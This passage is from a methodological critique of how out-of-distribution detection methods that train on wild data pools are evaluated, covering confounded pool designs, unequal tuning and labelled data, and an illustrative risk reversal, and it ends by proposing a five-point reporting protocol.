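These shifts are large compared with the differences between methods. When all the methods are trained on the same 10% pools, the additive rule beats the next-best pool-trained method by 0.014 to 0.021. Changing the pool moved the additive rule's score on places by 0.106, at least five times that margin.

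The share and the source of the out-of-distribution data changed together, which distorts the comparison. Each cell below gives the scores for house numbers, places and resized scenes, in that order.

| Pool OOD share | Random images | Same source as the test outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.289, 0.305, 0.187 | missing |
| 10% | missing | 0.221, 0.199, 0.215 |

Two experiments are missing, one with a pool containing 10% random images as OOD data and one with a pool containing 90% outliers from the test source. They would show the effect of matching the source at each OOD share.

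We can recover part of the answer if we assume that diluting a pool never helps, though the paper does not make this argument. Katz-Samuels and colleagues found roughly this when they varied π for WOODS. Under this assumption, the missing score for 10% random images is at least 0.289 on house numbers, so matching the source at that share improves the score by at least 0.068. On places, the improvement is at least 0.106. The observed improvements would then understate the value of a matching source, because its lower share put it at a disadvantage.

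The missing score is probably not much higher than 0.289. A weaker OOD signal should bring the rule closer to using top-class probability alone, which scores 0.307 on house numbers.

Resized scenes require a different assumption, that matching the source never worsens the score. A pool that is 90% resized scenes would then score 0.187 or better, and reducing that share to 10% would worsen the score by at least 0.028.

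### What the mismatch explains

The two pools that are 90% OOD differ only in the source of their outliers. Replacing random images with Open Images improves the score on places by 0.123 but worsens it on house numbers by 0.026 and on textures by 0.043. Open Images probably contains many scenes like those in the places set and few close-ups of house numbers. On places, the Open Images pool also scores better than the pool with outliers from the test source (0.182 versus 0.199), perhaps because its larger share of outliers makes up for the imperfect match. Mismatched pools therefore vary widely in how closely their outliers resemble those in the test set.

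Narasimhan and colleagues suspect that the pool-trained rule did poorly on mismatched mixtures because its density ratio estimates were poor. The Open Images results partly support this explanation by showing that changing the data source alone can change a score by more than a tenth.

The explanation doesn't fully account for two results. On resized scenes, both mismatched pools beat the matched one. On house numbers, the residual rule beats the pool-trained rule even when the sources match, so the mismatch can't be the only reason it wins. The low share might account for the rest, but only the missing experiments could show that. It would also help to check the estimated density ratios directly, which the paper doesn't do.

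The results for Outlier Exposure, which treats every pool input as an outlier, suggest that the share of random images in the pool matters. Among the four pool-trained methods, it ranks last on all six test sources when the pool contains 10% random images. At 90%, it ranks second on resized scenes and ties for first on places.

The WOODS experiments come closer to a full design, with three of the four cells filled for most sources. On house numbers, matching the source helped far more than raising the share. WOODS also detects resized scenes almost perfectly with a matched pool at π = 0.1. If the additive rule does too, its worse score on those scenes must have another cause, such as its mistakes on ID pictures or the scale of its density ratio. AUC-RC combines all of these in one number, so it can't show which one is responsible.

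One of the missing cells may be missing for a practical reason. A pool as large as the labelled half of CIFAR-100 contains 25,000 pictures, so at π = 0.9 it needs 22,500 outliers. The textures dataset has only 5,640 pictures, and some of those must be kept for testing.

### Unequal conditions

The methods in these experiments differ in more than their training pools. Some of the other differences are easy to defend, but readers still need to know about them.

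In the matched WOODS runs, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used 70% of each OOD dataset for training and validation. They set aside 30% of that portion, about 21% of each dataset, as known outliers for choosing settings. They tried six combinations of settings for WOODS and three for each of the two older pool-trained methods. They could argue that all three methods had the same validation images, none of which appeared in the test.

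In the mismatched runs, however, the validation outliers were random images, so matched and mismatched WOODS differ in the outliers used for tuning as well as those in the pool. The difference in tuning outliers probably accounts for only a little of the gap. Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose a method for choosing settings from held-out pool inputs, which would avoid the problem. They give a guarantee for this method but no experimental scores.

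The additive rule has another kind of advantage, because Narasimhan and colleagues tune λ, which controls the rejection rate, on samples that include the test outliers. An operator could meet a rejection budget by counting rejections in current traffic, but λ also affects the weight on g. The paper's appendix describes choosing, among the values of λ that meet the budget, the one with the lowest value of the objective. Computing the objective requires knowing which samples are OOD, which an operator with unlabelled traffic doesn't know.

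They also supply the true test share ρ, which gives the additive rule information about the test set that top-class probability can't use. The comparison is uneven even if an owner can estimate ρ from logs.

Franc and colleagues used part of each test OOD dataset for training. For most of these datasets, they trained on a random half of the images and tested on the other half. SSB-Hard has an average of 50 images per category, so their density-ratio model learned from about 25 images of each unknown category. Competing detectors such as ASH and ODIN used none of these training images.

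No test picture appeared in training, and the design fits the argument for using wild pools. If a site's users uploaded lorries last month, they will probably upload lorries next month, so a method should get credit for learning from the log of uploads.

The defence doesn't extend to conclusions about the method by itself. POSCOD's lead of more than ten points on SSB-Hard over the best untuned combination without a pool measures the combined value of the data and the method. But the comparison with SIRC, which used the same estimate of g, holds the data fixed. Splitting each OOD dataset by category instead of by picture would show how much of the advantage remains on new kinds of outlier.

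The amount of labelled data can differ too. Katz-Samuels and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues both got the pool's ID inputs by splitting the CIFAR training set in half. A split like this is hard to avoid because the benchmark has no unlabelled reserve. But if the methods they are compared with keep all the labels, pool-trained methods have a disadvantage they wouldn't have in practice, where a real log adds to the owner's labelled data.

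WOODS doesn't seem to have lost much accuracy on CIFAR-100, scoring 74.79% in the matched runs compared with 75.96% for the plain classifier. One reason may be that WOODS starts from a network already trained on CIFAR-100. Katz-Samuels and colleagues don't say whether that network was trained on the labels of the pictures that later went into the pool. If it was, it may have memorised the pool's ID pictures, which would make the outliers stand out more than they would in a real log.

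Unequal labelled data might also help explain a discrepancy in Narasimhan and colleagues' results. An appendix repeats the matched comparison for three sources to add two more baselines. The stated setting and the pool-trained scores are the same, but the rules without a pool score much better in the appendix.

| Test outliers | Pool-trained, both tables | Feature magnitude, main table | Feature magnitude, appendix | Residual, main table | Residual, appendix |
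|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.196 | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| Places | 0.199 | 0.318 | 0.210 | 0.324 | 0.236 |
| Open Images | 0.225 | 0.334 | 0.222 | 0.342 | 0.251 |

The choice of table changes the conclusion. In the main table, the pool improves the score on places by 0.119 over the better rule without a pool. In the appendix, the improvement is 0.011, and the rule based on feature magnitude does best on the other two sources. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

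If the appendix rules were trained on all 50,000 labels and the main ones on half, better classification would explain some of the drop in AUC-RC, but probably not all of it. In a balanced test set with inputs accepted at random, a classifier that mislabels 40% of ID pictures adds only 0.05 to AUC-RC. The score on Places fell by 0.108, so OOD detection must also have improved. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is hard to say how much the 10% pools helped.

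### A reversal with two detectors

The test mixture can hide the effect of a pool even when all other training conditions are equal. Suppose detectors A and B both accept 80% of ID inputs. Detector A accepts 40% of OOD inputs, and it accepts but mislabels 5% of all ID inputs. For detector B, the figures are 10% and 12%. These numbers are invented, but training on a pool could easily produce such a difference if it improved OOD detection and damaged the classifier.

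With a weight of 0.75 on accepted OOD inputs and 0.25 on ID mistakes, the risk on accepted inputs is

A: [0.25 · 0.05 · (1 − ρ) + 0.75 · 0.40 · ρ] / [0.80 · (1 − ρ) + 0.40 · ρ]

B: [0.25 · 0.12 · (1 − ρ) + 0.75 · 0.10 · ρ] / [0.80 · (1 − ρ) + 0.10 · ρ].

Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by 1 − ρ expresses both risks in terms of the odds t = ρ/(1 − ρ). Setting the two risks equal and multiplying out cancels the t² terms and leaves 0.16925 · t = 0.014, so the risks cross when t is about 0.083 and ρ is about 7.6%.

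| ρ | Risk of A | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.117 |

B has less than half the risk of A on a balanced test set, so its developers would credit the pool, but it has twice A's risk on a site where one upload in a hundred is OOD. This kind of reversal happens with real networks too. In the test-share experiment of Narasimhan and colleagues, top-class probability and the coupled loss switch ranks at a ρ of about 8%.

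B would always rank above A on a standard OOD benchmark, because B accepts 10% of OOD inputs and A accepts 40%. A would always rank above B on a selective-classification benchmark without OOD inputs, because A's error rate on accepted ID inputs is 6.25%, compared with 15% for B.

The crossing also depends on the weights given to the two kinds of mistake. It rises to 22% with equal weights and falls to 2.6% with a weight of 0.9 on accepted OOD inputs. A claim that one of these detectors is better is therefore incomplete without both the OOD share of the test data and the weights.

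The comparison fixes the ID acceptance rate, so the two detectors send different numbers of uploads to reviewers. At ρ = 0.5, A rejects 40% of uploads and B rejects 55%. If the reviewers can handle only 40%, the owners would have to loosen B's threshold before comparing the two, which would reduce B's advantage.

### A reporting protocol

Authors could prevent most of these problems by doing five things.

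1. Cross the pool's OOD share with its source, using at least two of each. The number of outliers should be reported as well as the share, because a pool of 25,000 contains 22,500 outliers at π = 0.9 and 2,500 at π = 0.1. An extra pool with 2,500 outliers and 278 ID pictures would keep the high share but not the high count, and so help separate dilution from scarcity.

2. Give every method the same labelled ID data. If half of a training set goes into the pool, methods without a pool should learn from the other half, and so should any network that a pool-trained method starts from. A second result for the methods without a pool, using all the labels, would show how much the split costs.

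3. Choose settings without outliers from the test source. Authors can use held-out pool inputs, as Katz-Samuels and colleagues suggest, or outliers from a third source.

4. Report ID acceptance, accepted ID mistakes and OOD acceptance separately at several thresholds, so that readers can work out the risk for any ρ and any cost.

5. Give intervals for the differences between methods. These should cover both repeated training and the limited number of test pictures.

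The fourth item requires slightly more than most papers on OOD detection already report. Katz-Samuels and colleagues, for example, give the OOD acceptance rate at 95% ID acceptance, along with accuracy on all ID inputs. In their matched runs, WOODS mislabels 25.21% of ID inputs. Since the threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs, the fraction both accepted and mislabelled is between 20.21% and 25.21%. That 5-point range is wider than the 4.3-point difference in accuracy between the plain classifier and Outlier Exposure, so these figures don't show where the ranking of those two methods would reverse.

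The fifth item matters especially for reversals. Suppose detector A's 40% OOD acceptance rate came from only 96 pictures, about the number in the 1% test sets of Narasimhan and colleagues. Its standard error would be 5 percentage points. Moving the rate two standard errors either way would put the crossing anywhere from 5.8% to 11.1%, even if every other rate were exact.

Narasimhan and colleagues give 95% intervals for the pool with random images, and say that their best rule differs significantly from the baselines in each case. Their intervals contradict this on places, where the best additive rule scores 0.306 ± 0.016 and Outlier Exposure scores 0.304 ± 0.006. They give no intervals for the Open Images pool or the matched pools, so any comparison between pools lacks a measure of noise for at least one of the pools.

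None of the four evaluations in the next table meets the whole protocol.

| Evaluation | Share crossed with source | Equal labelled ID data | Settings chosen without test outliers | Separate ID and OOD rates | Intervals or standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz-Samuels and colleagues | three of four cells | among pool-trained methods | in mismatched runs only | mostly | for pool-trained methods |
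| Narasimhan and colleagues | no | unclear | no | no | for one pool |
| Franc and colleagues | share varies, source always matches | yes | yes, with weights from the formula | as areas, not rates | none in the main tables |
| Shah | one cell | yes | separate validation outliers | mostly | no |

Recent work has not closed the gap. Abbas and colleagues (2025) made their main comparisons at a single default share of 0.5. Shah's 2026 test on apple leaves does better in some respects. Shah trained every method on the same 8,527 labelled leaves and used the same 1,600 pictures for every method that needed outliers. Validation used another 400 pictures from the same collection, and none of the cars, textures and flowers in the test. But Shah reports the best configuration from a small search for each method without saying how "best" was judged, and does not repeat the runs.

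The leaf experiment would also take little extra work to complete. The existing run covers ImageNet-O pictures at a share of about one half. A full design for cars needs three more pools, each with the same 1,505 leaves. One would add 1,600 cars, another 167 ImageNet-O pictures, and the third 167 cars. Adding 167 pictures gives a share of 10%. The car dataset has 8,041 pictures, so more than 6,000 would be left for the test.
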